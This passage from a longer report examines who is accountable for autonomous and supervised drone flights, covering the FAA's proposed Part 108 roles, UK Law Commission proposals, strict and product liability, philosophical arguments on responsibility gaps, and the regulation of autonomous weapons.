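The FAA (2025) published Part 108, its proposed replacement rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, in the Federal Register on 7 August 2025 (90 FR 38212). The operator would become responsible for the safety of its flights and would appoint people to two main roles, neither of which is pilot in command.

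The first is the operations supervisor, a manager who would be "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft", in the FAA's words as quoted by Pilot Institute. This is almost the same wording as the old rule for pilots, but it covers a whole fleet. Despite the title, the supervisor would not watch the flights. The operator, not the FAA, would check that its supervisor has enough training, experience or expertise. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary of the proposal, adds that the supervisor would also make sure the other staff are properly trained.

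The second role, the flight coordinator, is closest to what earlier sections call a supervisor. Coordinators oversee individual flights and intervene if needed, and they would not have to hold a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. Instead, according to Pilot Institute, they would need five supervised hours on the particular model of drone, and at least five hours on it in every 12 months after that. They could work up to 50 hours a week and 14 hours a day, which is a very long shift for work in which monotony is one of the main hazards.

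An FAA design requirement called "simplified user interaction" limits what a coordinator could do to an aircraft. The drone has to keep itself stable through bad weather and equipment failures without a human pilot's continuous involvement. A coordinator would presumably choose from a few orders, such as hold, return or land. If none of these is the right response, nobody on the shift can fly the drone manually instead, so the operator has to find out before approval whether the list of orders is long enough.

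Sources differ on whether every operation would need a coordinator. Pilot Institute lists the coordinator among the roles operators must fill, and even recreational flyers, who would not need an operations supervisor, would have to keep the drone within 10 nautical miles of a coordinator. In Zoldi's account of the industry meeting, having a coordinator is one of several ways to qualify to supervise a whole fleet. For anyone planning flights with nobody watching, this is the first point to check in the final rule.

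Under section 108.210(b), an operator could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal conditions and in emergencies. The drone's maker would have to publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its operating instructions. That ratio will depend mostly on whether the maker tests what happens when many alerts arrive at once.

### Permits and certificates

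The FAA would authorise operators in two ways. The figures below come from Pilot Institute's guide.

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Smaller, lower-risk operations | Larger or heavier fleets and denser areas |
| Parcel delivery | Up to 100 aircraft, 55 pounds each | Up to 110 pounds each, often with no limit on numbers |
| Surveys and inspection | Up to 25 aircraft, 110 pounds each | Up to 1,320 pounds each |
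| Population below | Up to the third of five density categories | The fourth category and above as well |
| Company systems | Operations manual, named staff, regular reports | The same, plus a training programme, a ground-risk assessment and a safety management system |

A firm with five light inspection drones would probably qualify for a permit, which lasts 24 months. Amazon would not, because its MK30 is too heavy and its fleet of nearly 400 drones is too large.

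The safety management system is the most important difference for accountability. It is a standing process for finding, recording and fixing hazards, and checking that the fixes work. Requiring one would let the FAA act against a company that never followed up an earlier cable strike, without waiting for another crash or having to find an individual who made a mistake.

Both kinds of operator would send the FAA monthly flight totals and report emergency deviations and similar events within 10 days. Manufacturers would keep flight data for at least two years and provide it on request. Pilot Institute expects the reports to include near misses, which would give regulators some of the figures that companies now keep private.

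### Objections, and the state of the rule in December 2026

Industry groups mostly like the shift of responsibility from pilot to company. Experts at the meeting that Zoldi describes praised it for relieving individual pilots of liability they cannot reasonably carry, but complained that operators of aircraft with proven airworthiness would not get enough freedom in return. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, called the proposal a strong foundation but wanted a better transition for existing operators, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Issues Initial Analysis of FAA’s Part 108 BVLOS NPRM*.

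Cost is the main worry for small firms. The presenter in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) doubted that the average user could cope with the paperwork, and Commercial UAV News' *The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations* predicts that both fixed and recurring costs will rise. The objection has some force, because a company with two employees would have to fill roles designed for one with two thousand. The FAA partly allowed for this. Nilsson notes that a certificate holder who performs every function alone would be exempt from several safety-management requirements.

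Pilots of crewed aircraft object mainly to the proposed right-of-way change. AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* reports that firefighting, crop-dusting and balloon pilots also joined the association in asking for greater data transparency.

A harder problem is whether one manager can exercise "final authority" over thousands of flights a day. At Amazon's current rate, an operations supervisor would be responsible for about 250 take-offs an hour, day and night. The supervisor has final authority only if they can delay a software update, close a route and stop take-offs without first asking the people whose delivery targets would suffer. Someone formally in charge can still be outranked, as at Docklands, where the pilot in command was junior to the copilot. A regulator should therefore check who can overrule the operations supervisor, as well as the supervisor's qualifications.

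The final rule, due on 7 December, was still under White House review when Ryan reported on it on the 3rd, so nobody outside the government yet knows which of these roles it will keep unchanged. The FAA missed the deadline for the proposal by almost a year. When it reopened comments in January, it asked only about right of way and electronic position-sharing, so the staffing rules did not get a second round of comments. On 3 November, the FAA published a privacy notice about the records it will keep on applicants. USI (2026), a drone training institute, says the notice does not change the rule's status.

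Until the rule takes effect, operators may get individual approval faster through a newer route than through the traditional exemption. Section 927 of the 2024 FAA Reauthorization Act lets the FAA waive any of its regulations for a drone operation without finding that the flights benefit the public, according to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026). The applicant must still make a full safety case.

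### European rules and the Law Commission's line

In the EU's "specific" category, the operator must name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the operation is autonomous, allocate the pilot's duties among other people or systems in its procedures. These duties include avoiding collisions, staying within the authorised limits and keeping away from emergency responders. EU countries set their own penalties, so the same failure can bring a heavier penalty in one country than in another.

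The UK kept this system when it left the EU. In its final report, published on 20 May 2026, the Law Commission recommends keeping the line between remotely piloted and autonomous flight where it is, so a supervisor who can change an aircraft's course would still count as its remote pilot. Some people in the industry wanted a new legal role of "flight supervisor" for someone managing many aircraft. The Commission decided against it because it found the role hard to tell apart from a remote pilot's and too new to define, and because it wanted to stay consistent with existing drone rules and the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international aviation law.

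British and American law could therefore treat the same employee very differently.

| | US Part 107 | US Part 108 as proposed | UK with the Law Commission's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the person who watches and can order a landing | Remote pilot in command | Flight coordinator | Remote pilot |
| Responsible for safety in flight | That person | The operator, through its operations supervisor | That person, with the operator |
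| Aircraft per person | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | As many as the person can safely manage | The CAA decides for each operation |
| If nobody can intervene | No provision | Depends on the final wording | The operator |

Under the British approach, there is always an identified person responsible, which helps accountability, but that person has a pilot's duties and may be watching dozens of aircraft. The Law Commission recommends that the law state explicitly that one remote pilot can serve several aircraft, if the CAA authorises this. Most people who wanted an upper limit on the number of aircraft per pilot did not want a fixed number, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, and the Commission left the decision to the CAA. The CAA would therefore have to make sure that remote pilots can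 carry out their legal duties.

For commercial transport, the Commission would go further and give the remote pilot all the responsibilities of an airliner's commander. On passenger flights, the remote pilot would have to check that the aircraft is airworthy and properly loaded, see that passengers are wearing seat belts, and refuse to carry anyone dangerously drunk. Others could carry out these tasks, but the remote pilot would remain responsible for them.

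When nobody can intervene in a flight, someone else must take on most of these duties. The Commission considered giving them to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a "flight supervisor" who could not affect the flight but would handle checks and reports. It made no formal recommendation because nobody yet knows what such flights will look like, but it broadly prefers the operator. One company would then be legally responsible for the whole operation and could delegate the practical tasks.

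The Commission firmly recommends requiring operators of autonomous drones in the specific category to use a drone that can perform duties such as avoiding collisions by itself, including breaking off a flight that endangers people. It found that an operator would struggle to assign such duties to a particular person when nobody is involved in the flight. The recommendation is more realistic than the present rule, but after an accident, an operator that had chosen a capable drone could argue that it complied even though the drone failed. The operator's duty would then be only as strong as the test evidence that the drone can perform these tasks. Drafters should add a duty to stop flying when experience shows that the drone is not capable of them.

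The Commission would also require flight data recorders on autonomous drones, which would help settle such arguments. It does not expect autonomous flight in the medium term. The government's interim response was due in November 2026, and its full response is due by May 2027.

### Penalties, compensation and criminal guilt

Responsibility for a flight can mean three different things, and a company may be liable in one sense and blameless in the other two.

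| | Regulatory penalty | Compensation | Criminal guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The aviation authority | The injured person, or an insurer | A public prosecutor |
| What they must prove | A breach of a rule or approval, even if nobody was hurt | Harm, and in some systems also fault or a defect | An offence, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Usual outcome | Fine, suspension or new conditions | Payment | Fine or prison |
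| Does insurance pay? | Usually not | Yes, up to the policy limit | No |

In the US, the FAA can fine drone operators up to $75,000 per violation and suspend a pilot's certificate. For a large company, the FAA's power to ground its fleet is a much greater threat than the fine.

In the UK the first and third columns overlap, because article 265 of the Air Navigation Order 2016 makes breaches of many safety rules criminal offences. The Law Commission found the article complicated and unclear in places, especially about what counts as a defence, and wants the government to rewrite it. Prosecutions are rare, but the defences will matter more as the work shifts to companies, because an operator needs to know whether following an approved procedure is a defence.

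More serious offences depend on a person's state of mind or on how badly they behaved. Under the same Order, a person must not recklessly or negligently let an aircraft endanger people or property. That can apply to a manager who launches a drone knowing its obstacle sensors are faulty, as well as to a pilot. If somebody dies, the company itself can commit corporate manslaughter when a gross failure in how senior managers ran its activities played a substantial part. None of these offences requires manual control of the drone, but prosecutors would need records of who knew what, so the companies' internal logs matter as much for criminal cases as for investigations.

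The Law Commission also wants to update offences that assume people are on board. Under current UK law, only someone inside an aircraft can commit hijacking, so a person who seized a drone by hacking it would have to face other charges. The Commission would extend the offence to people outside the aircraft and to control by technological means. It also recommends a specific offence of acting as remote pilot of a passenger aircraft while impaired by drink or drugs.

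### Who pays for damage on the ground

Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the aircraft caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. The UK applies it to damage on the ground under section 76 of the *Civil Aviation Act 1982*. The aircraft's owner pays, or the company that has leased it long term. The reasoning is that people on the ground gain nothing from the flight, cannot protect themselves from it and are badly placed to investigate it. These reasons apply more strongly when software is flying, and the Law Commission concluded that the system will continue to work for drones.

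Under strict liability, a court also does not need to decide whether software can be negligent or whether a neural network's choice was reasonable, because a reasonable choice is no defence. The owner can still recover the money from someone else later. The law firm Weightmans (2024) notes that operators may bring contract or liability claims against their suppliers.

Germany also makes the aircraft's keeper strictly liable, up to a cap that depends on the aircraft's weight. Most US states instead apply ordinary negligence law, so the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A few states, including New Jersey and Delaware, have strict liability for ground damage. With software in control, a negligence case is about choices the company made before the flight, such as the test programme, the map survey, the wind limit and the number of aircraft per supervisor.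 The injured person needs the company's documents to prove this, which makes the case slow and expensive, so a modest claim may not be worth bringing.

A third route is product liability, a claim against the maker for a defective product. In the UK the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies, and the Law Commission began a separate review of it in 2025 because of doubts about AI and automation. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. The directive makes three changes that matter for drones:

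- Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside the drone or separately, so the supplier of a planner can be liable as well as the drone's maker.
- The maker stays liable for defects that come from its later updates, and for missing updates needed for safety, as long as these are within its control.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect is likely.

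The last change would help most in cases like the one at Richardson, where outsiders cannot tell what sent the drone into a wall. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property that a business uses only for work, so a building firm could not claim for a crane. The directive does not bind the UK.

Insurance ensures that a liable company can pay. EU rules, which the UK kept, require commercial aircraft under 500 kg to have cover of at least 750,000 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit) per accident, or about a million dollars. The Law Commission wants the UK government's current review of drone insurance to consider the risk of each operation, one person flying several aircraft, insurers' access to incident data, and war risk.

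Minimum cover may not be enough for a fleet. If a network outage brings 20 drones down in 20 gardens, the policy has to specify whether that is one accident or 20. With a limit of £750,000 per accident and 20 claims averaging £60,000, the total of £1.2 million would exceed the cover if the insurer treated the outage as one accident. An operator should settle this wording before increasing the number of aircraft per supervisor.

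Insurance premiums alone may do little to make a large company safer. If a collision occurs on 1 flight in 200,000, in line with the rough estimate for Amazon, and costs $20,000 on average, collisions cost 10 cents a flight, or about $220,000 a year at 6,000 flights a day. A company of Amazon's size could pay that indefinitely without fixing the cause, so the pressure to fix it has to come from the regulator's power to stop the flights.

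### A correct abort that injures someone

A hypothetical company in an English town owns its delivery drones, and one employee watches 20 of them. A drone has just delivered a parcel when the headwind strengthens. Its software calculates that it can no longer reach base without using its reserve, picks an empty lawn, checks it with cameras and descends at 1 metre per second. When the drone is 2 metres up, a woman steps out from behind her shed. A propeller cuts her hand, and surgery and lost earnings cost her £45,000. According to the logs, every rule worked as the CAA had approved.

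She can claim the £45,000 from the company under section 76. She has to show that a drone injured her while it was landing and how much she lost. The fact that the abort was correct does not reduce the sum. The company's insurer pays, less any excess. If the company had leased the drone from its owner long term and supplied its own crew, it would be liable instead of the owner.

Small changes in the facts would change this result. If she had run out and grabbed the drone to stop it landing on her roses, the company would argue that she was negligent. Read literally, the Act removes strict liability when the victim's negligence contributed to the harm, although a court might reduce the damages instead. If the drone had landed safely and its battery had burned her half an hour later, it would no longer have been "landing", so she would probably have to prove negligence, for instance that the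 company knew where the drone was and failed to warn her.

She might also sue for trespass. Section 76 protects aircraft that fly over land at a reasonable height and the "ordinary incidents of such flight", but an unplanned landing on a lawn may not count as one. At present the protection depends on compliance with air navigation orders, many of which have little to do with intrusion. The Law Commission would make it depend on rules that limit intrusion, such as those on height and breaking off dangerous flights. A trespass claim would add little to her compensation, but one could matter to a neighbour whose garden the company's drones use repeatedly without hurting anyone.

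The insurer may then try to recover the money from the drone's maker. The decision to abort was right, so the dispute would be about the landing check. The drone was descending at 1 metre per second and was two seconds from the ground when she appeared, and the software could have stopped the descent or climbed away. If the cameras detected her and the drone continued, the maker would have to explain the defect. If the shed hid her until the last moment, perhaps no camera system could have helped, and the owner's insurer would bear the loss.

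The CAA would look at the whole flight. The employee could have ordered a hold, so the flight had a remote pilot and was not autonomous. But with 20 aircraft to watch and two seconds to act, nobody could reasonably expect them to intervene. The CAA would have better reason to examine the take-off. If the forecast already exceeded the company's wind limit, the launch broke the conditions of the authorisation, however well the drone flew afterwards. If the forecast was within the limit, the CAA may have no breach to penalise, but it could still require a larger energy reserve or a warning sound during emergency landings.

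A criminal case would fail on these facts, since nobody was reckless or negligent. It would be stronger if drones had narrowly missed people stepping out from behind sheds on three earlier landings, and a manager had received the reports but kept the drones flying to meet a sales target.

In most of the United States, the same woman would have to prove negligence to recover anything from the operator, and the company's best defence would be that the drone aborted correctly. Her lawyer would have to challenge earlier decisions, such as the size of the reserve or the choice of gardens as landing sites. In New Jersey, the owner would be liable without proof of fault, as in England.

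Without the employee in the example, the flight would be autonomous in law. The claimant's case would not change, because strict liability never depended on a pilot. Only the company would answer to the CAA, and prosecutors could consider only decisions people had made before take-off. If all those decisions were careful, the claimant would still be compensated, but nobody would be to blame. Some philosophers regard this as a responsibility gap, and others as an ordinary accident.

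## Judging whether anyone can fairly be held to account

The woman in the garden gets her £45,000 because English law makes the company liable for injuries its drone causes while landing, regardless of fault. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, but it partly determines whom prosecutors charge and whom companies dismiss. Blaming the wrong person can also leave the cause in place, because a company that dismisses a supervisor may see no need to change the number of aircraft each supervisor watches.

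### Answering for a flight without being to blame

*The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025) is a NASA study of aircraft that would use software to keep clear of each other. It defines responsibility as the obligation to carry out a task, authority as the right to make decisions, and accountability as the obligation to answer for an action or a failure to act. An operator can delegate responsibility and authority to software, but people must remain accountable, either individually or as an organisation. Lacher and colleagues expect accountability to move from pilots and air traffic controllers to the companies that run the flights, and possibly to the firms that supply them with traffic data.

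Lacher and colleagues take it as a sign that nobody has divided the work finely enough when several parties seem to share accountability for something, which can lead to scapegoating. In aircraft maintenance, for example, the mechanic is accountable for the repair, the airline for hiring and training the mechanic, and the pilot for checking that somebody has signed off the repair. At Tolleson, "avoiding obstacles" would be too broad a task to give to anyone. An operator can split it into watching for new cranes, updating the map, deciding what the sensors must detect, and stopping take-offs after a lost signal, and name one accountable person for each.

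A regulator with such a list knows whom to question after a crash, but being on it does not make a person guilty. Aviation depends on what safety specialists call a just culture, in which staff report errors and hazards openly because the aim is to learn, not to punish. Philosophers, unlike NASA, use "responsibility" to mean that somebody deserves praise or blame, and they disagree about whether using software can lead to harm for which nobody is to blame.

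### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was the first to set out the problem under that name. He had worked as a programmer before turning to philosophy, and his argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. The user answers for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the maker answers for its defects.
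3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither maker nor user can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it has more information than a person, acts too quickly, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control to be blamed fairly for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns from video which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The staff on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can argue that the learning method was sound and the mistake came from what the vehicle learned after landing. Matthias expected society to go on using such machines, so he concluded that it would have to find a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

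Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses a similar argument to conclude that armies should not use such machines at all. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that fighting a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths, and he rejects each candidate. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they did not control what it learned from experience. The commanding officer sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible.

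### Testing the argument on a delivery drone

It is reasonable to require that people had control before blaming them for a crash, but not before making them pay compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, yet strict liability makes a drone's owner pay without any proof of control. If delivery drones do create a responsibility gap, it therefore concerns blame rather than compensation.

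The learning premise fits these drones badly. Matthias's hardest cases involve machines that keep learning while they work, whereas the two Pendleton crashes followed an update that Amazon's engineers had written and chosen to install. A neural network is difficult to read, as Matthias points out, but if it doesn't change between updates, engineers can still replay the flight and study its choice. A safety monitor also limits the harm that an unpredictable planner can do. The premise would be much stronger for a company that let each aircraft learn from its own flights, because tests of one aircraft would then be weak evidence about the others.

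The supervision premise is only partly right. Nobody could have intervened in the last two seconds over the lawn, but Amazon's staff had more than seven minutes at Tolleson to stop the second take-off. Matthias also includes cases where supervision is impossible for economic reasons, but a company that assigns 100 aircraft to one person has chosen that limit and can hardly use it as an excuse.

Sparrow's argument applies to even fewer drones. He grants that a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that it sometimes hits the wrong thing may be enough like long-range artillery that the officer who fires it accepts the risk. His dilemma arises when a machine chooses its own targets for its own reasons. A drone that picks a lawn using conditions engineers wrote falls far short of that.

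In the remaining cases, the engineers, the company and the regulator were all careful and somebody was hurt anyway. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Both points seem correct for parcel delivery. Matthias himself describes a remotely driven Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. He treats this as an accident for which nobody is to blame and society shares the cost. The injury in the garden is the same kind of accident, provided that the victim is compensated and given an honest explanation.

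### Foresight, consent and the company's own answer

Before most crashes, though, somebody knew about the risk. At the rough rate estimated earlier, Amazon's drones hit a structure about once a month, so the company can be almost sure of another collision without knowing which wall or cable it will involve. Matthias considers this kind of knowledge useless for assigning responsibility, because a statistic about lifts in general doesn't guarantee how any one lift will behave. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk even when they don't know whom it will hurt, like a driver who speeds past a school. Schieman grants that, in an obvious sense, people are responsible even for what armed robots do after people release them.

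Foreseeing a risk justifies blame only for the decision to run it, so blame depends on whether that decision was reasonable. After the Waco drone hit a cable in 2025, Amazon knew that a drone climbing away from a delivery could hit one. Amazon deserves much more blame for Huntington Woods than for Waco if it changed nothing, and less if it made a sensible change that failed. A regulator that approved the flights with the same information shares the blame.

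Another answer is to have someone accept responsibility in advance. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person could take on a socially prestigious office and, in exchange, agree to answer for what a machine does, even with no other link to its acts. The operations supervisor in the proposed Part 108 resembles this arrangement, which guarantees that there is always a named person who is responsible and who knew the terms.

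Agreeing to take the blame does not by itself make the blame deserved. The person must also get something meaningful in return. A senior manager with a high salary and the power to ground the fleet does, while an hourly worker who signs the same clause because the job requires it gets very little. A reviewer can check whether the person who accepted responsibility has ever stopped flights against the wishes of the sales department, and what happened to that person afterwards.

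A company can also be held to account when no single employee is guilty. It can explain what happened, pay, change its rules and lose its permission to fly. Amazon's change to its height sensing after Pendleton was useful whether or not any one engineer deserved blame. Matthias came to see companies as central, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

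The people in a company can suffer, and they change their behaviour when it loses money or permits, even though the company itself cannot suffer and Sparrow's point about punishing machines therefore seems to apply to it. The greater danger is that a corporate apology protects a guilty individual. If a manager read three reports of near misses and kept the drones flying, both the manager and the company should answer for it.

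### The person nearest the crash

Sometimes a person gets blame that belongs elsewhere, which is the reverse of an accountability gap. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver. The human nearest to the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main aviation example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the usual protections against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot began to correct the angle, the readings became valid again and the warning returned,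 which made the correction seem like the mistake. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

The official French report listed several causes, including how the aircraft's systems presented information to the crew, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also found a bias in certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, only the human can be found to have malfunctioned.

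The pattern appeared again in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

The safety driver and the Air France crew did make mistakes, and being in a crumple zone does not make a person innocent. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often blame is misplaced. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, partly because the news came out only after months of inquiry and the technician had no way of seeing the fault. Misplaced blame is therefore most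 likely when a crash becomes public at once and an employee had a screen showing a warning.

A supervisor with 20 aircraft is in that position. In the earlier example of a network outage that triggers 20 alerts at once, the fifteenth drone waits seven minutes. Suppose its battery runs too low for it to keep hovering, and it follows its preset rule, lands on a cycle path and breaks a rider's arm. The log contains an alert at 14:02 and the supervisor's response at 14:09. A newspaper could truthfully report that the drone's pilot left a warning unanswered for seven minutes, and in the UK the supervisor would probably be the remote pilot in law.

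A better test is whether an alert, well-trained colleague in the same chair could have reached the fifteenth drone in time. That colleague could not have, so the supervisor cannot deserve blame for the delay. Blaming the supervisor could be fair if they were asleep or had ignored a display that ranked this drone first. Otherwise, the blame should go to whoever set the ratio of 20 drones to one supervisor, chose a rule that allows landing on cycle paths, or decided that colleagues would not share the alerts.

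A drone company can protect its supervisors by logging the length of the queue with every alert, and by recording who approved the number of aircraft per supervisor and on what evidence. Supervisors also need the right to refuse more aircraft. The records will sometimes count against the company, but staff have reason to worry if it declines to keep them.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats in the debate on autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the control a person must have over a machine that can kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it with two necessary conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), and intended the definition to cover civilian machines too.

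Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Good results alone do not prove tracking, because it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. They describe software that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies almost perfectly. Somebody then noticed that it was looking for snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

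The Amazon drone that delivered a package into a swimming pool may have had the same weakness. People want the box to land where the customer can pick it up dry. Software that checks only for a flat area without obstacles will choose correctly over thousands of lawns but fail over water. A tracking test has to include cases where the drone should drop the package as well as cases where it should refuse, since a drone that always refused would pass a test made up only of hazards.

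The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs, programs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Responsibility can therefore start well before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but they are still responsible for having started to drink.

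Accountability has a gap when one person understands a system's limits and another accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The Docklands drone show came close to this. The pilots knew they were in charge but did not know that their screen showed the wind speed, so much of the responsibility lies with the company, which decided not to train them on the new software.

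On this account, control does not require a joystick, or even a person watching, so a legally autonomous cargo flight over empty sea could meet both conditions. Supervision is not sufficient either, and a supervised fleet over a suburb could fail them. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since an officer who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon against a town has control of the weapon. The definition leaves open how reliably a system must respond to reasons and whose reasons count. For example, if a neighbour does not want drones flying over their property, somebody has to decide whether the route planner should take that into account.

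These questions turn the two conditions into something a reviewer can check.

| Condition | Question for the operation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Which reasons should stop a flight or a drop, and who chose them? | A dated list with an owner, covering neighbours as well as customers |
| Tracking | Would the drone have acted differently if the hazard had been there? | Paired trials at the same spot, with and without a person, a wire or a paddling pool |
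| Tracking | When a person changes their mind, how soon do the aircraft respond? | The time from closing a route to the last drone leaving it |
| Tracing | Who can explain what the system cannot detect? | An interview with that person, with examples from recent flights |
| Tracing | Does that person expect to answer for a crash? | Their job description, and their own account of it |
| Tracing | Do the supervisors believe anything about the drone that its engineers know to be false? | The same short quiz on its limits, given to both groups |

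The quiz is probably the easiest of these checks and the most revealing, because it can expose, before anybody gets hurt, the divided knowledge that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about. Restricting where a vehicle operates also helps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot handle cyclists, and a delivery company can likewise keep a drone that cannot detect thin cables away from streets that have them.

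### Armed drones as the hardest case

An armed drone, unlike a delivery drone, is built to do harm. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Most military drones do not meet this definition, and a weapon can meet it without any artificial intelligence.

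The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from a UN panel of experts, which reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had picked a particular victim by itself. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link, some drones can complete an attack after a pilot has marked the target on the camera image. Because a person chooses the target, these are not autonomous weapons under the usual definition.

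Other weapons in Ukraine may go further, but A News notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. Wreckage cannot show this either, because a drone leaves the same crater whether a person or software chose the target. Mission logs would, but armies at war rarely publish them. It is therefore well established that armies have weapons with autonomous functions, but much less certain how often software alone has chosen whom to attack.

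Sparrow foresaw part of this in 2007. He accepted that requiring a person to approve every lethal attack would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but he predicted that the pace of battle and the vulnerability of radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. He also noted that approval loses some of its value when the person relies on software to identify the target.

### What the US directive requires

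The 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as the most commonly cited definition. It includes weapons that an operator could still override. Under European civil aviation law, however, a flight is not autonomous if a remote pilot can intervene. The same supervised drone could therefore count as autonomous under the weapons definition but not under the aviation one.

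The 2023 edition requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it gives no number or test for "appropriate". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks. The directive is internal policy, so the department can revise it without new legislation.

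### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

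Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", and that both the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, adds that Russia dragged out the talks, while more than 100 states, including Ukraine, supported or would have accepted a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block agreement.

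The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, so supporters could pursue a treaty there instead, but the countries whose armies have the most autonomous weapons might not join.

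According to Hepworth and colleagues, the expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The new phrase gives governments more room for interpretation. It also makes the reviewer's questions above more important, because whoever decides what a context requires will decide how much human control there is.

### From control to command

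Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They argue that the idea of control holds armies back because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their model is mission command, a practice in Western armies where a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. The commander still decides roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress.

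The proposal describes well what a person supervising many machines can do. A delivery supervisor who orders a return without steering is already commanding in this sense. But the proposal's criticism applies to a narrower idea of control than the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend, which allows a commander to be far from the attack in distance and time.

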